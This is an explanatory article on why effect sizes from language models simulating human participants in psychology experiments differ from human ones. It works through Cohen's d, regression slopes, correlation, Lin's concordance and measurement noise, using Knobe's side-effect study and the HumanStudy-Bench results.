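# Why effect sizes from simulated participants differ from human ones

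## What a simulated experiment is and how its effects are measured

A simulated experiment is a study of human behaviour in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers in place of human participants. A researcher tells the model whom to play, gives it the text that a human participant would have read, and records the reply. A model prompted to answer as one person is a simulated participant. With a few hundred simulated participants, the researcher has a data set in the same format as one from humans and can analyse it in the same way.

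Researchers simulate experiments mostly because it is faster and cheaper than running them on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using the results. Some researchers check that a model matches people in one setting and then let it replace people in related settings. Others want a rough first look to help them decide which study to run on people next. Both uses require the simulation to get something right about human behaviour. In most experiments this is an effect, which is the change in people's answers when the researcher changes one thing about their situation. Simulated effects often differ in size from human ones.

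### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked whether people's idea of acting intentionally depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. He recruited 78 people in a Manhattan public park and randomly gave each person one of two versions of a short story, or vignette. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants the profit. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The help version is almost word for word the same, with "help" in place of "harm".

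Each person then said whether the chairman had intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment, and rated from 0 to 6 how much blame (or praise) he deserved. In the harm condition, 82% said he had acted intentionally, compared with 23% in the help condition. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the wording is the likely explanation for such a wide gap.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this experiment and eleven other classics of psychology and economics for language models. They start with a persona prompt, the text that tells the model whom to play. In one version, they tell the model that it is a human participant in a psychology experiment, give it an age, gender and level of education (in their example, a 21-year-old female college student), and ask for a concise answer in the requested format. Other versions leave out the personal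 details or add a short life story. The agent design is the base model plus everything it is told about whom it plays and how to answer.

The model then receives the stimulus, which is either the harm story or the help story, followed by Knobe's own questions. It replies in text, which has to be converted into data. In a companion paper on the same twelve experiments, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had a second language model copy each answer into a fixed format, with instructions not to fill in anything missing. Each reply becomes one row in a table, with the story used, a yes or no, and a number from 0 to 6.

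The researchers repeat this until they have as many simulated participants as Knobe had people, 39 per condition. The simulated participants all come from one model, unlike Knobe's 78 people in the park, who had all lived different lives. The simulated answers can differ only because the prompts differ or because the model generates its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls that randomness, and Liu and colleagues set it to 1.0 so that the answers would vary.

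Finally, the researchers run the same statistical test on the simulated answers as on the human ones. The model answers as one person who has read one story, and isn't asked what Knobe found or what it thinks people in general would say. The effect appears only when the researchers compare the two groups.

Liu and colleagues did this with ten models and four agent designs. The median share of "intentional" answers was 95.7% for the harm story and 0% for the help story. So the simulated participants made the same distinction that people make, but much more starkly.

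### Raw effects, standardised effects and significance

How much larger the simulated effect is than the human one depends on the measure. The raw effect is the difference between conditions in the units of the outcome. For Knobe's participants it is 82 minus 23, or 59 percentage points, and for the simulated ones it is about 96. On a rating scale, the raw effect is a number of scale points. When Knobe pooled this experiment with a second one about a lieutenant and his soldiers, average blame was 4.8 and average praise was 1.4, a difference of 3.4 points.

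Raw effects are easy to read but hard to compare across experiments, because a percentage point and a scale point have no common measure. Researchers therefore often use a standardised effect, and the usual one is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean in one condition − mean in the other) ÷ (standard deviation of responses within conditions)

The standard deviation is a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from their average. A *d* of 1 means that the two conditions differ by as much as one person's answer typically strays from the average of their own group. With yes/no answers, a condition in which a share *p* says yes has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest at fifty-fifty and falls to zero when everyone agrees. Treating the two simulated medians as if they came from one sample, the sums are:

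| | People | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| "Intentional", harm story | 82% | 95.7% |
| "Intentional", help story | 23% | 0% |
| Raw effect | 59 points | 96 points |
| Standard deviation within conditions | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Cohen's *d* | 1.5 | 6.7 |

The raw effect is 1.6 times too large and the standardised effect more than four times too large. Most of the extra inflation comes from the denominator, which measures how much answers vary. Simulated participants who read the same story give nearly the same answers, so the denominator is very small. Hullman and colleagues warn that when a model's answers vary less than people's do, Cohen's *d* and tests of significance are both affected, whatever happens to the averages. A report that simulated effects are "four times too large" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether those effects are raw or standardised.

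Any effect measured on a sample is also uncertain. Its standard error is the typical amount by which the estimate would change if the researcher repeated the experiment with a new sample of the same size. For Knobe's 59-point effect, the standard error is about 9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41 to 77. By convention, an effect is statistically significant when it is so large relative to its standard error that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time if the two conditions were really the same. For Knobe's result, that probability is less than 0.1%.

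Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect, even in human experiments. In one of the well-known studies that *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) reran, participants read about a water shortage and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they trusted others to save water. The text called the people involved either "consumers" or "individuals". The original study, with 77 participants, found that the word "consumers" lowered trust by 1.25 points (*d* = 0.87). The rerun, with 6,608 participants, found a drop of 0.18 points (*d* = 0.12). Both results are significant, but the smaller effect is more so, because the standard error fell from about 0.3 points to about 0.04.

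This matters more with simulated participants, because the sample can be as large as the researcher is willing to pay for. Liu and colleagues generated 6,588 simulated participants across their twelve experiments at a cost of between $0.20 and about $10, depending on the model and agent design. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many answers cuts it to a tenth. With enough answers, almost any difference between conditions, however trivial, becomes statistically significant. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu and colleagues fixed the simulated sample at the size of the original human one, because choosing the size freely would have let them create or remove statistical significance.

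The water study also shows that the human effect size is itself an estimate. Compared with the original study, a simulated *d* of 0.3 would be an attenuation, meaning an effect in the human direction but too small. Compared with the rerun, it would be an exaggeration, meaning an effect in the human direction but too large. Knobe's effect replicated well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives a *d* of 1.45 for the original and 1.75 for the rerun in *Many Labs 2*. The simulated figure in the table is far above both.

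### What the size is for

For some purposes, a simulation only needs to get the direction of an effect right, such as whether a message raises trust in vaccines. The purposes that researchers usually mention also require the size of the effect. Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* lists pilot studies and the estimation of sample sizes among the uses. In the same article, Luke Hewitt, a research fellow at Stanford, says that before testing a way to shift climate attitudes or increase trust in vaccines he would "definitely first simulate that experiment".

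When simulated experiments are used to choose among interventions, it matters most that they rank the effects correctly. A health agency with ten candidate messages and money to test two wants to know which two have the largest effects, and all ten may well have effects in the same direction. If every simulated effect is exactly double the human one, the ranking is unchanged and the agency can still identify the best messages. If the simulation gets the order wrong, the agency may test the wrong two.

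A simulation that ranks every message correctly can still lead researchers to recruit too few people for the study that follows, because the required sample depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb says that a two-condition experiment needs about 16/*d*² people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. A researcher who believed the original figure of 0.87 for the water study would recruit about 21 people per condition. If the true effect is 0.12, the study needs about 1,100 per condition, and with 21 it has roughly a 7% chance of a significant result. Because the rule squares *d*, even a twofold overestimate means recruiting only a quarter of the people required.

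Practical importance usually depends on the raw effect. For example, whether a reminder letter is worth its postage depends on how many more people attend their appointments, which can't be judged from a *d* that is large mainly because the answers were unusually uniform.

### "Flattening" and "precision"

Liu and colleagues write in *HumanStudy-Bench* that simulated effect sizes are "flatter and wider" than human ones. This wording often causes confusion, but it means that simulated effect sizes vary more across findings. When effect sizes from many findings are plotted as a distribution, the human curve has a tall peak because human effects tend to be similar in size, while the simulated curve is low and broad because simulated effects range from very small to very large.

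In the Stanford article, Nicole Meister, a graduate student in electrical engineering, says that language models "can misportray and flatten a lot of groups". She means that a model's answers are too alike, so real differences among people disappear. Flattening reduces the spread of responses, which is the standard deviation of answers across participants within one condition. The spread of effects is the standard deviation of effect sizes across findings. A simulation can have too little spread of responses and too much spread of effects. As the table above shows, this can happen when near-unanimous answers make the denominator of *d* small, which moves the standardised effect further from zero.

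The term "precision" can also mislead. Most statisticians call an estimate precise when its standard error is small. By "poor precision", Liu and colleagues mean a low correlation between simulated and human effects across findings. Simulated effects can therefore have small standard errors and still be imprecise in this sense.

In one of the twelve experiments that Liu and colleagues simulated, Princeton students had rated, on an eleven-point scale, how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. The effect is the gap between the two ratings given by the same participant. The students rated the average student 1.71 points higher than themselves, while the median gap among simulated participants was 0.63 points. Generating a hundred times as many simulated answers would greatly reduce the standard error, but the estimate would still be about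 0.63, more than a point below the human figure.

### Too large, too small and too scattered

The published results appear inconsistent. Hullman and colleagues, summarising large replication efforts, report that simulated effects were larger on average than human ones. In the drinking experiment, the simulated effect was much too small. *HumanStudy-Bench* describes effects that are too scattered, which is a separate problem from being too large or too small.

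Simulated effect sizes differ from human ones partly because models differ from one another, even on a single experiment. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used a study in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines, and the other also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on their accuracy. For each human rating, they wrote a prompt describing the person, the headline and any label. They then gave the prompts to three models at temperature zero and analyzed the answers in the same way as the human ratings.

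They measured the effect of the labels as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the labels account for once other factors are set aside. For people it was about 0.003. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came close, at 0.002, and Google's Gemma 2 was too low, at 0.001. Meta's Llama 3.2 reached 0.168, more than fifty times the human value. Because eta squared grows with the square of an effect, the gap is smaller in terms of Cohen's *d*, but still large at about eightfold (roughly 0.9 against 0.1). The Llama model is small, with about three billion parameters, and better models may well avoid errors this large.

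A single model can reproduce some effects much more accurately than others, and a better model would not obviously fix this unevenness. People in the same study rated headlines that favoured their own political side about half a point higher than headlines that favoured the other side. Llama's simulated participants, who responded strongly to the labels, showed no such gap. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of the human gap and Gemma 36%. The twelve classic experiments show the same unevenness on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues left out human effects close to zero and found that, among simulated effects in the same direction as the human ones, 54% were either less than half or more than twice the human size. Overestimates were more common than underestimates.

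When errors go in both directions, all three complaints can be true of the same data. Suppose three experiments have human effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a simulation returns 1.0, 0.1 and 0.7. The average simulated effect is 0.6 and the average human effect is 0.4, so the simulation exaggerates by half on average. In the second experiment, however, the simulated effect is only a quarter of the human one. The simulated effects also span more than twice the range of the human effects, and the experiment with the weakest human effect has the strongest simulated one.

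## What slope, correlation and spread each reveal

When some simulated effects are too large and others too small, their average can look right even though most of them are wrong. Researchers therefore plot each finding as a point, with the human effect on the horizontal axis and the simulated effect on the vertical axis. If every simulated effect were exactly right, all the points would lie on the diagonal where the two are equal. When the human effect is positive, a point above the diagonal means the simulated effect is too large, a point between zero and the diagonal means it is too small, and a point below zero means it is in the wrong direction.

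Researchers then usually fit a least-squares line, the line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible in total. Its slope is the average change in the simulated effect per unit of human effect. It is tempting to read a slope of 0.4 as "simulated effects are 40% of the human size". That reading is sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong, as two invented simulations of the same four findings show:

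| | Finding A | Finding B | Finding C | Finding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human effect | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Attenuated simulation | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Scattered simulation | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Both simulations have a slope of exactly 0.4. In the attenuated simulation, every effect is 40% of the human one. In the scattered simulation, the effect is tripled for A, reversed for B, doubled for C and halved for D. Its average effect is 0.5, the same as the human average.

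Classifying each finding separately shows how the two simulations differ. Among effects in the human direction, Liu and colleagues count those below half the human size as attenuations and those above twice the human size as exaggerations. They chose a factor of two because the average gap between original studies and human replications in large replication projects falls within it. They exclude human effects with a *d* below 0.2. By this rule, the attenuated simulation contains four attenuations, while the scattered one contains one exaggeration (A), two effects exactly on the limits (C and D), and one effect excluded for being in the wrong direction (B).

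### Why a slope below 1 does not prove that effects are smaller

The slope depends on the covariance, which measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together. To get it, take each finding's human effect minus the human average, multiply by the simulated effect minus the simulated average, and average these products over the findings. The slope and the correlation both start from this number and divide it by different things:

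slope = covariance ÷ (spread of human effects)²

correlation = covariance ÷ (spread of human effects × spread of simulated effects)

Multiplying the correlation by the spread of simulated effects and dividing by the spread of human effects gives back the slope:

**slope = correlation × (spread of simulated effects ÷ spread of human effects)**

In both invented simulations, the covariance is 0.02 and the spread of human effects is 0.224, whose square is 0.05, so both slopes are 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4. The spread of simulated effects is 0.089 in the attenuated simulation, which gives a correlation of 1 and a spread ratio of 0.4. In the scattered simulation it is 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.18 and a spread ratio of 2.24. The scattered simulation's effects vary more than twice as much as the human ones, and its slope is low only because their order barely matches that of the human effects.

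This happens with real data too. For one agent design in *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu and colleagues report a slope of 0.526 and a correlation of 0.313. They describe the slope as an overall dampening trend, but by the identity above, the simulated effects must have had about 1.7 times the spread of the human ones.

A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee that simulated effects match human ones. A correlation of 0.5 and a spread ratio of 2 also give a slope of 1, although many of the individual effects would be far off. Errors can be large even when the slope is 1 and the correlation is perfect. If a simulation returned 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 for human effects of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the slope, correlation and spread ratio would all be 1, but every effect would be 0.5 too large. The error would show only in the averages or in where the line crosses the vertical axis.

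The correlation alone doesn't show how large the effects are, because multiplying every simulated effect by ten leaves it unchanged. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) could therefore report both strong correlations and systematic overestimation in the same archive. For the health agency choosing among its ten messages, the correlation is the more useful of the two figures, though a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the effects, would be better still.

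All of these numbers also depend on whether the plot shows raw or standardised effects. Suppose a simulation's raw effects are 40% of the human size, but the standard deviation of its answers is only a quarter of the human one. Each Cohen's *d* is then 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 times the human one, so standardising the same answers changes the slope from 0.4 to 1.6. If the simulated answers are unusually uniform in only some experiments, standardising enlarges those effects more than others and can change the correlation too. Raw effects avoid this problem, but they can be compared on one plot only if the outcomes share a scale.

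### Predicting the human effect from the simulated one

Someone who uses a simulation has the opposite problem from someone who evaluates it. They know the simulated effect and want to know what human effect to expect. The regression for that purpose has the axes swapped, with human effects as the outcome and simulated effects as the predictor. Its slope is

reverse slope = correlation × (spread of human effects ÷ spread of simulated effects)

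For the attenuated simulation, the reverse slope is 2.5. A simulated effect of 0.32 correctly predicts a human effect of 0.8, and the predictions for the other three findings are also correct. For the scattered simulation, the reverse slope is 0.08. Its line predicts a human effect of 0.56 when the simulated effect is 1.2, and 0.44 when the simulated effect is −0.2. Guessing the average human effect of 0.5 every time, without the simulation, would be almost as accurate.

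One slope is the reciprocal of the other only when the correlation is perfect. In general, the product of the two slopes is the square of the correlation, which is 1 for the attenuated simulation and about 0.03 for the scattered one. A researcher who saw the slope of 0.4 and multiplied the scattered simulation's effects by 2.5 would predict a human effect of 3.0 for finding C, where the true figure is 0.6.

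The two regressions can seem to contradict each other. Suppose the human effects are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a simulation returns them in a slightly wrong order, as 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Its average and spread are exactly right, but the correlation is 0.6, so both slopes are 0.6. A researcher who regresses simulated effects on human ones might conclude that the simulation shrinks effects, because simulated effects rise by only 0.6 for each 1.0 rise in human effects. A colleague who runs the reverse regression might conclude that the simulation exaggerates effects, because human effects rise by only 0.6 for each 1.0 rise in simulated effects. Both regressions are correct, but neither conclusion follows, because whenever a correlation is imperfect, findings that are extreme on one axis tend to be less extreme on the other. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A published slope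 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which effects were on the horizontal axis, what the correlation was, and how the averages compared.

### Lin's concordance

Researchers who want one score for both pattern and size often use Lin's concordance, a coefficient that the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989. Liu and colleagues chose it for *HumanStudy-Bench* because the ordinary correlation would give a perfect score to a simulation that inflated every effect tenfold. Concordance is the correlation multiplied by a second factor:

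factor = (2 × spread of human effects × spread of simulated effects) ÷ (spread of human effects² + spread of simulated effects² + difference in averages²)

The factor is 1 when the two averages are equal and the two spreads are equal, and it falls towards 0 as the averages or the spreads differ more. Concordance can therefore reach 1 only when every point lies on the diagonal.

For the attenuated simulation, the numerator is 2 × 0.224 × 0.089 = 0.04. The denominator is 0.05 + 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.148, where 0.09 is the squared gap between the averages, 0.5 and 0.2. The factor is therefore 0.27, and since the correlation is 1, the concordance is also 0.27. Most of the loss comes from the gap between the averages, since the factor would be 0.69 if only the spreads differed.

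The scattered simulation has the right average, so its factor is 0.224 ÷ (0.05 + 0.25) = 0.75. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.18 gives a concordance of 0.13. Both simulations score badly, but multiplying the other simulation's effects by 2.5 would make it perfect, while no multiplication would improve the scattered one much. A reader who saw only 0.27 and 0.13 could not tell this. Reporting the factor and the correlation separately, as Liu and colleagues do, is much more informative. Their companion paper describes an agent design that resembles the scattered simulation, with a factor of about 0.96 and a correlation of about 0.30.

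The same paper gives another way to read the score:

concordance = 1 − (mean squared difference between simulated and human effects) ÷ *V*

Here *V* is the mean squared difference expected if the two sets of effects kept their averages and spreads but were uncorrelated. Expanding the square gives the mean squared difference as the sum of the two squared spreads and the squared difference in averages, minus twice the covariance. *V* is the same sum without the covariance term. Subtracting the ratio from 1 therefore leaves twice the covariance divided by *V*, which is the correlation times the factor. For the attenuated simulation, the mean squared difference is 0.108 and *V* is 0.148. For the scattered one, they are 0.26 and 0.30, so its effects are only 13% closer to the human ones, in squared terms, than uncorrelated effects would be.

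Concordance doesn't measure how large the errors are, because *V* depends on the simulation's own average and spread. A simulation that returns 0.5 for every finding has no covariance with the human effects, so its concordance is 0. But its mean squared difference is only 0.05, less than half the attenuated simulation's and less than a fifth of the scattered one's. The mean squared difference, or its square root, is therefore useful alongside concordance for anyone who cares mainly about the size of the errors.

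### Noise in the human effects

The calculations so far treat the human effects as exact, but each one is an estimate from a sample, and its sampling error moves the point left or right on the plot. Some large human estimates are large partly by chance, and a good simulation will not reproduce that chance error. This sideways scatter makes the line flatter, an effect called regression dilution, and can make an accurate simulation look like one that shrinks effects.

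*Reflection on modern methods*, a methods paper about measurement error, gives the formula for the simplest case:

observed slope = true slope × (true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance))

A variance is a squared spread. In this plot, the true variance measures how much the real human effects differ across findings, and the error variance measures how much variance sampling error adds. The fraction in brackets is the reliability of the human effects. The formula assumes that the errors average zero, have the same variance for every finding, and are independent of the true effects and of one another.

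The dilution can be large. For a two-condition experiment with *n* participants in total, Liu and colleagues use √(4/*n* + *d*²/2*n*) as the standard error of Cohen's *d*. Suppose that the true human effects are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and that a simulation reproduces them perfectly, with so many simulated participants that its own sampling error is negligible. On average over many repetitions of the human experiments, a researcher should expect roughly the following:

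| People per condition | Standard error of human *d* | Reliability | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With 25 people per condition, a perfect simulation would have about the same slope as the attenuated one in the invented example. The same problem occurs in other fields. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive or Constrained?* discusses the hypothesis that the body partly compensates for exercise by spending less energy elsewhere. Supporters pointed to slopes below 1, but errors in measuring activity would push the measured slope below 1 even without compensation. The paper recommends comparing the measurement errors on the two axes, checking the correlation (a low one makes dilution more of a concern), and trying other kinds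 of regression.

Sampling error in the simulated effects moves points up and down. This lowers the correlation and widens the spread of simulated effects, but on average it doesn't change the slope. In the reverse regression, which predicts human effects from simulated ones, noise in the human effects makes the slope less certain without biasing it, while noise in the simulated effects shrinks it toward zero. Noise in the simulated effects is usually the easier problem to deal with, because a researcher can generate more simulated participants. If the next simulation will be just as noisy as the past ones, the shrunken slope is the right one for predicting human effects from it, because it gives noisy simulated effects less weight.

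A researcher can also correct the correlation for noise. Charles Spearman, a psychologist, worked out the method in 1904, and it is now called disattenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of human effects × reliability of simulated effects)

The researcher estimates the reliability of the human effects by subtracting their average squared standard error from their observed variance, then dividing the result by the observed variance. Suppose the human effects in the invented example are estimates from 100 people per condition. About 0.02 of their variance of 0.05 is then noise, so the reliability is about 0.6. Dividing the scattered simulation's correlation by the square root of the reliability raises it from 0.18 to about 0.23, which is still very low. Dividing the simulation's slope by the reliability raises it from 0.4 to about 0.7.

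Disattenuation can fail when there are few findings or the human studies are small. With 25 people per condition, the expected error variance would be about 0.08, more than the observed variance of 0.05, so the estimated reliability would be negative and the correction meaningless. Less extreme cases can produce "corrected" correlations above 1. The correction also doesn't remove systematic errors. Journals have tended to publish significant results, so early estimates of human effects are often too large, as in the water study. An accurate simulation would look attenuated compared with these inflated effects, even after correction for random noise.

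A researcher can work out the highest score possible instead of correcting the observed one. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu and colleagues treated 43 published effects as the truth and drew two imaginary replications of each, with sampling noise appropriate to the original sample size. The concordance between the two sets averaged 0.928 over 1,000 draws. In the companion paper, they compared one set of imaginary replications with the published effects, which gave 0.972. The second figure should be higher, since only one side of the comparison has added noise. Both are probably a little too high, because the published effects already contain noise and the method treats their whole spread as real. Still, sampling noise is small compared with the differences among those effects, so it can't account for a very low score on the twelve experiments.

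### The choice of findings and the coding of signs

The correlation also depends on which findings are on the plot. If a simulation's effects equal the human ones plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.89 when the spread of human effects is 0.4, but only 0.45 when the spread is 0.1. The correlation falls because the real differences between findings are smaller, while the simulation's errors are the same size. Statisticians call this range restriction.

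In this example the true slope is 1 for both sets of findings, but the reverse slope drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Noise in the human estimates would widen the difference between the sets. With 100 people per condition, the observed slope would be about 0.9 for the wide set and about 0.33 for the narrow one, because the same sampling error makes up a larger share of the narrow set's smaller variance.

The health agency's ten candidate messages address the same subject and aim at the same outcome, so their effects are probably similar. A high correlation across an archive of very different experiments would then make the agency too confident that the simulation could rank them. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in megastudies, which test many treatments at once, and a narrower range of effects may be part of the reason.

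The correlation can also change when nothing about the data does. The sign of an effect depends on which condition the researcher subtracts from which. Knobe's effect is +59 points as harm minus help and −59 points as help minus harm. Switching the order reverses the human and the simulated effect together, which moves the point to the opposite side of the plot. In the scattered simulation, suppose that the researcher had subtracted the other way round for findings A and C:

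| | Finding A | Finding B | Finding C | Finding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human effect | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Scattered simulation | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0.4 |

The correlation is now 0.99 instead of 0.18, the slope is 1.07 instead of 0.4, and the concordance is 0.70 instead of 0.13. The simulation still triples one effect, reverses one, doubles one and halves one. When the human effects have mixed signs, a simulation gets much of its correlation just from matching those signs. When all human effects are coded as positive, the correlation depends on whether the simulated effects are larger where the human effects are larger, which is much harder to achieve.

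Mixed signs are reasonable when the direction of each effect is a real question and the researcher fixes the order of subtraction by a rule that applies to every study, such as treatment minus control. When the order is arbitrary, a researcher can code every human effect as positive or force the line through zero. A line through zero has the same slope whichever order the researcher subtracts in, because reversing the signs of both the human and simulated effects leaves their product unchanged. That slope is 0.4 for the attenuated simulation and 0.9 for the scattered one. The 0.9 reflects the scattered simulation's roughly correct average effect size but barely reflects how badly it orders the findings.

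## Wide and poorly ordered effects in twelve classic experiments

Real results can look much like the invented example of a scattered simulation. When Liu and colleagues simulated twelve classic experiments, the size of a simulated effect poorly predicted the size of the human one, whichever model and prompt they used. In the cases they plotted, simulated effects also varied much more from finding to finding than human effects did.

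### The experiments and the agent designs

Liu and colleagues chose the twelve experiments from about 100 candidates. They wanted papers with complete materials, clear statistical tests and effects that later researchers had replicated, and they excluded studies that needed special equipment such as brain scanners. A language model extracted the design and results of each paper and drafted the code to rerun it. Human reviewers then checked the extracted details and the code.

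| Experiment | Comparison |
|---|---|
| False consensus | How common people think a choice is, among those who would make it and those who wouldn't |
| Anchoring | Estimates of an unknown quantity after a high or a low number |
| Framing | Choices between the same options worded as gains or as losses |
| Representativeness | How likely people think a sample is when it looks typical or untypical |
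| Beauty contest | Guesses at a set fraction or multiple of the group's average guess |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation by players who know the opponent's move and players who don't |
| Bargaining | Offers to a partner who can refuse them and to one who can't |
| Trust game | Money sent to a stranger, with or without a report on earlier players |
| Intentional action | Judgements of harmful and helpful side effects (Knobe's chairman) |
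| Impression formation | Impressions of a person after "warm" or "cold" in a list of traits |
| Minimal groups | Favouritism among people who identify strongly or weakly with a group set by coin toss |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Students' own comfort with campus drinking and the comfort they expect in others |

They ran these on ten models with four versions of the prompt, making forty agent designs. The first version gives only instructions for answering, a role-play version casts the model as a human participant, and the other two add demographic details or a backstory.

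The original samples ranged from a few dozen people to more than 2,100. Many of the papers report several findings, and 43 of these have a usable human Cohen's *d*.

### One score for existence and one for size

Liu and colleagues check simulations with what they call the probability alignment score, which changes gradually with the evidence. They avoid the simplest check, which is whether the simulated effect is significant when the human one is, because it treats *p*-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposite results, although the evidence is almost the same.

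They first turn each test result into a Bayes factor, the number of times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor of *B* means that the effect exists with probability *B* ÷ (1 + *B*). They calculate this probability for the human data and for the simulated data, and combine the two:

agreement = (human probability × simulated probability) + (1 − human probability) × (1 − simulated probability)

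This is the probability that the effect exists in both populations or in neither. In the false consensus experiment, the human evidence is so strong that the probability of an effect is almost exactly 1. If a simulation gives a weak result with a Bayes factor of 0.15, its probability of an effect is 0.15 ÷ 1.15 = 0.13, so the agreement is also about 0.13. (Liu and colleagues print 0.20, but their formula gives 0.13.) If the human evidence is unclear, with a probability of 0.5, the agreement is 0.5 whatever the simulation shows.

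The full version of the score separates positive from negative effects, so a simulated effect in the wrong direction scores close to zero even if it is highly significant.

For size, the score is Lin's concordance between simulated and human effects, weighted so that each of the twelve studies counts equally. A simulation can score well on existence and badly on size, or the reverse. *Validated Hypotheses as a Lens for Human-Likeness Evaluation in AI Agents* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the companion paper, lists both scores for all forty agent designs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details had the highest agreement on existence, 0.531, but a concordance of only 0.143. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with the role-play prompt had the highest concordance, 0.265, but its agreement on existence, 0.363, was below the average for the forty designs.

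### Reading the slope of 0.526

The slope of 0.526 and the correlation of 0.313 in the August 2026 text of *HumanStudy-Bench* also come from Claude Haiku 4.5 with the role-play prompt. By the slope identity, its effects are 0.526 ÷ 0.313 = 1.68 times as spread out as the human ones.

The reverse slope, for predicting human effects from simulated ones, is 0.313 ÷ 1.68, or about 0.19. If one simulated effect is 1.0 higher in *d* than another, the best guess is that the corresponding human effect is only 0.19 higher. The squared correlation is about 0.10, so a linear prediction from the simulated effects accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the human ones.

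This calculation assumes that the plot has simulated effects on the vertical axis. The caption identifies only a diagonal and a regression line, not the axes. But Liu and colleagues call the simulated effects "flatter and wider", which fits only if those effects are on the vertical axis. If the axes were swapped, the same slope and correlation would mean that the human effects were 1.68 times as spread out as the simulated ones.

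An earlier version of *HumanStudy-Bench* has the same kind of plot for Mistral Small Creative with backstories. The slope is 0.726, closer to 1 than Claude's, but the correlation is also low, at 0.331, and the effects are even more spread out, at 2.2 times the human spread. The reverse slope is 0.15, so a one-unit increase in Mistral's effects predicts a slightly smaller increase in human effects than a one-unit increase in Claude's does.

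### Is the problem the order or the scale?

Concordance is the correlation multiplied by a factor that measures how closely the averages and spreads match, so we can work out which of the two lowers the score more. For Claude Haiku 4.5 with the role-play prompt, Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29 and a factor of 0.90. (The correlation differs slightly from 0.313, probably because the concordance weights studies equally.) Perfectly matched averages and spreads would raise the concordance only from 0.265 to about 0.29, while a perfect correlation with the same factor would raise it to 0.90.

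None of the forty agent designs had a correlation above 0.31, while the factor ranged from 0.35 to 1.00. Differences in concordance between designs also followed the correlation (*r* = 0.73) more closely than the factor (*r* = 0.53). Liu and colleagues conclude that pattern, rather than scale, limits concordance, and the arithmetic clearly supports this for the best designs.

They go too far, however, in adding that the models have already learned roughly the right magnitude of human effects. The factor is a lenient measure of magnitude. When the averages are equal, a simulation whose effects are 1.68 times as spread out as the human ones still gets a factor of 0.88. Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel out in the average, as they did in the scattered simulation. And some agent designs get the scale badly wrong. With equal averages, a factor of 0.35 would require effects more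 than five times, or less than a fifth, as spread out as the human ones.

Chance error in the human studies can't explain the low correlations. Liu and colleagues used hypothetical human replications to estimate a ceiling of 0.928 for concordance, and the best concordance is only about 29% of that. The correlation between those replications was 0.932. If we take this as the reliability of the human effects, correcting for their noise raises the observed correlation from 0.313 to 0.313 ÷ √0.932, or 0.32. If the simulated effects were as noisy as the human ones, the corrected correlation would still be only 0.34.

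Noise in the human effects could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.313 only if its variance were about nine times that of the real differences between findings. By Liu and colleagues' figures, the noise variance is about 7% of the variance of the real differences.

### The rescored results

In the September 2026 version of the companion paper, Liu and colleagues rescored the simulations under stricter rules. They looked for later human evidence on each hypothesis and dropped those with mixed, contrary or missing evidence, which left 45. For 21 of these, a later experiment or meta-analysis had tested the same or a very similar comparison and found an effect in the same direction. For the other 24, the later evidence supported the broader phenomenon but not the exact comparison. They also changed how they averaged the agreement scores so that a few extreme values could no longer dominate.

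The best concordance rose slightly, to 0.292, about 30% of the companion paper's ceiling of 0.972. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano with the role-play prompt was at or near the top. It is the agent design that resembles the scattered simulation, with nearly the right scale but a correlation of only about 0.30.

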